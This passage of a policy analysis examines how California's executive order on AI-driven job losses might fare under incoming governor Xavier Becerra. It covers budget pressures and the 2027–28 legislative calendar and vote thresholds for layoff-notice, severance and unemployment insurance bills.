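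The order doesn't end when Newsom leaves office, because a California executive order normally stays in force until a governor rescinds or replaces it. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's 2005 order on greenhouse gas targets, for example, still guided state policy under his successor, Jerry Brown. Newsom's order gives EDD work through 2027, a year into Becerra's term. If the labor agency hasn't finished a report due in November, it still has to do so.

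In practice, Becerra will decide how much the order matters. He can cancel it in a day, or appoint a labor secretary with other priorities and let the unfinished work stall. He can also ask the agency for everything it sent Newsom and publish it, which would cost almost nothing and give legislators material to work from before they write their 2027 bills.

Becerra's campaign platform fits the order well in general terms. In Xavier Becerra's campaign's *Artificial Intelligence*, he promised to:

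- track AI's effects on wages, employment and job losses continuously, and use the results to decide how to spend money on training;
- work with the Legislature, schools and industry on training programs and support for people changing jobs;
- pursue human review of automated decisions that seriously affect someone's livelihood;
- give state employees a voice before an agency automates their work.

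Becerra also said the government must be ready to adjust "tax, spending, and regulatory priorities" if AI changes the economy quickly. That could cover almost anything the labor agency might propose, but the platform contains no position on layoff notice, severance, unemployment benefits or Work Sharing, and it sets no amounts or dates. He promised support for workers that goes beyond "plans that exist only on paper," a fair standard for judging what he does with the November submissions.

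Becerra was more specific about entertainment. Ten days before the primary, he released a seven-point plan for jobs in the industry that included larger tax credits and AI protections for performers, according to TheWrap's *Xavier Becerra Unveils Plan to Protect Hollywood Jobs*. There is no comparable plan for customer service workers or young programmers.

His position on AI safety has already changed. In September he had not committed to firm policies, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026), but two months later he said the safety report gave him a starting point. He might respond to a public jobs report the same way. This is only one example, though, and safety rules cost the state much less than larger unemployment benefits would.

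Money could limit the next governor early, because the state constitution requires him to propose a budget by January 10, six days after he takes office. Walters (2026) points out in his CalMatters column *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that politicians who want tougher rules on AI also depend on gains in AI stocks to support the budget. If those stocks fall, tax revenue could drop in the same year that technology companies lay people off. A program that relies on that revenue would be short of money when workers most needed it, so a reserve or a dedicated payroll contribution would be safer.

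### The 2027–28 session

As of December 6, there was no jobs bill based on the November submissions. Bills from the previous session had expired, and the new Legislature was due to first meet the next day. Four lawmakers had drafted bills on AI safety, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), and Newsom planned an order to help agencies prepare for them. Searches found no similar preparation for changes to layoff notice or worker support.

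Newsom has almost no chance of signing a jobs bill. In a regular session, legislators generally can't hold a hearing on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, so a bill introduced on December 7 would normally wait until January 7, three days after he leaves office. A house can waive the wait with a three-quarters vote, and the wait doesn't apply in a special session. Newsom left open calling a special session on AI when he spoke to reporters on September 30, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The later push for one concerned safety, though.

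A bill on layoff notice would therefore probably follow the ordinary calendar. The approximate dates below come from the pattern of recent odd-numbered years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | Legislators can start introducing bills |
| January 10, 2027 | Governor's budget proposal is due |
| About February 19 | Last day to introduce most bills |
| Late May | Appropriations committees decide on costly bills in the first house |
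| Early June | Bills must pass the first house |
| June 15 | Legislature must pass the budget |
| Late August | Appropriations committees decide on costly bills in the second house |
| Mid-September | Final votes for the year |
| Mid-October | Last day for the governor to sign or veto |
| January 1, 2028 | Usual start date for new laws |

Most bills need a simple majority, which is 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. That is enough to lower Cal-WARN's thresholds, lengthen its notice period or require severance. An urgency measure, which takes effect immediately, needs two-thirds, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. So does a tax increase, which probably includes raising the wage limit for unemployment insurance contributions.

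SB 951 passed both houses with more than two-thirds of the vote, but its supporters can't count on the same votes for a tax. The bill cost most employers little, and some members who voted for it have since left the legislature. The unemployment insurance proposals are therefore the hardest to pass, even though California's debt makes them among the most pressing.

Some help for workers could come sooner. EDD can use its existing powers to promote Work Sharing or write to claimants about training grants. If it needs money for this, legislators can include it by majority vote in the budget for the fiscal year that starts on July 1. They can also pass related changes in law alongside the budget, and these can take effect as soon as the governor signs them. This route gives the public less time to examine the details, so it is better suited to adding advisers than to creating a new severance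 rule.

If a legislator introduced a bill in February 2027 to require notice for layoffs of 25 people, and Becerra signed it in October, it would take effect on January 1, 2028. Because employers must give 60 days' notice, the first layoffs clearly covered would come on or after March 1, more than 21 months after Newsom signed the order. If the bill stalled in 2027, the legislator could try again in 2028, but the rule would normally start in 2029.

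Bills on hiring may move even more slowly. EDD's report on AI and hiring isn't due until January 1, 2028, so opponents of a hiring-freeze notice can argue that legislators should wait for it, as they did with the labor agency's review in 2026. Legislators could avoid another year's delay by asking EDD for an interim report in the spring of 2027, before the Appropriations committees decide which bills survive.
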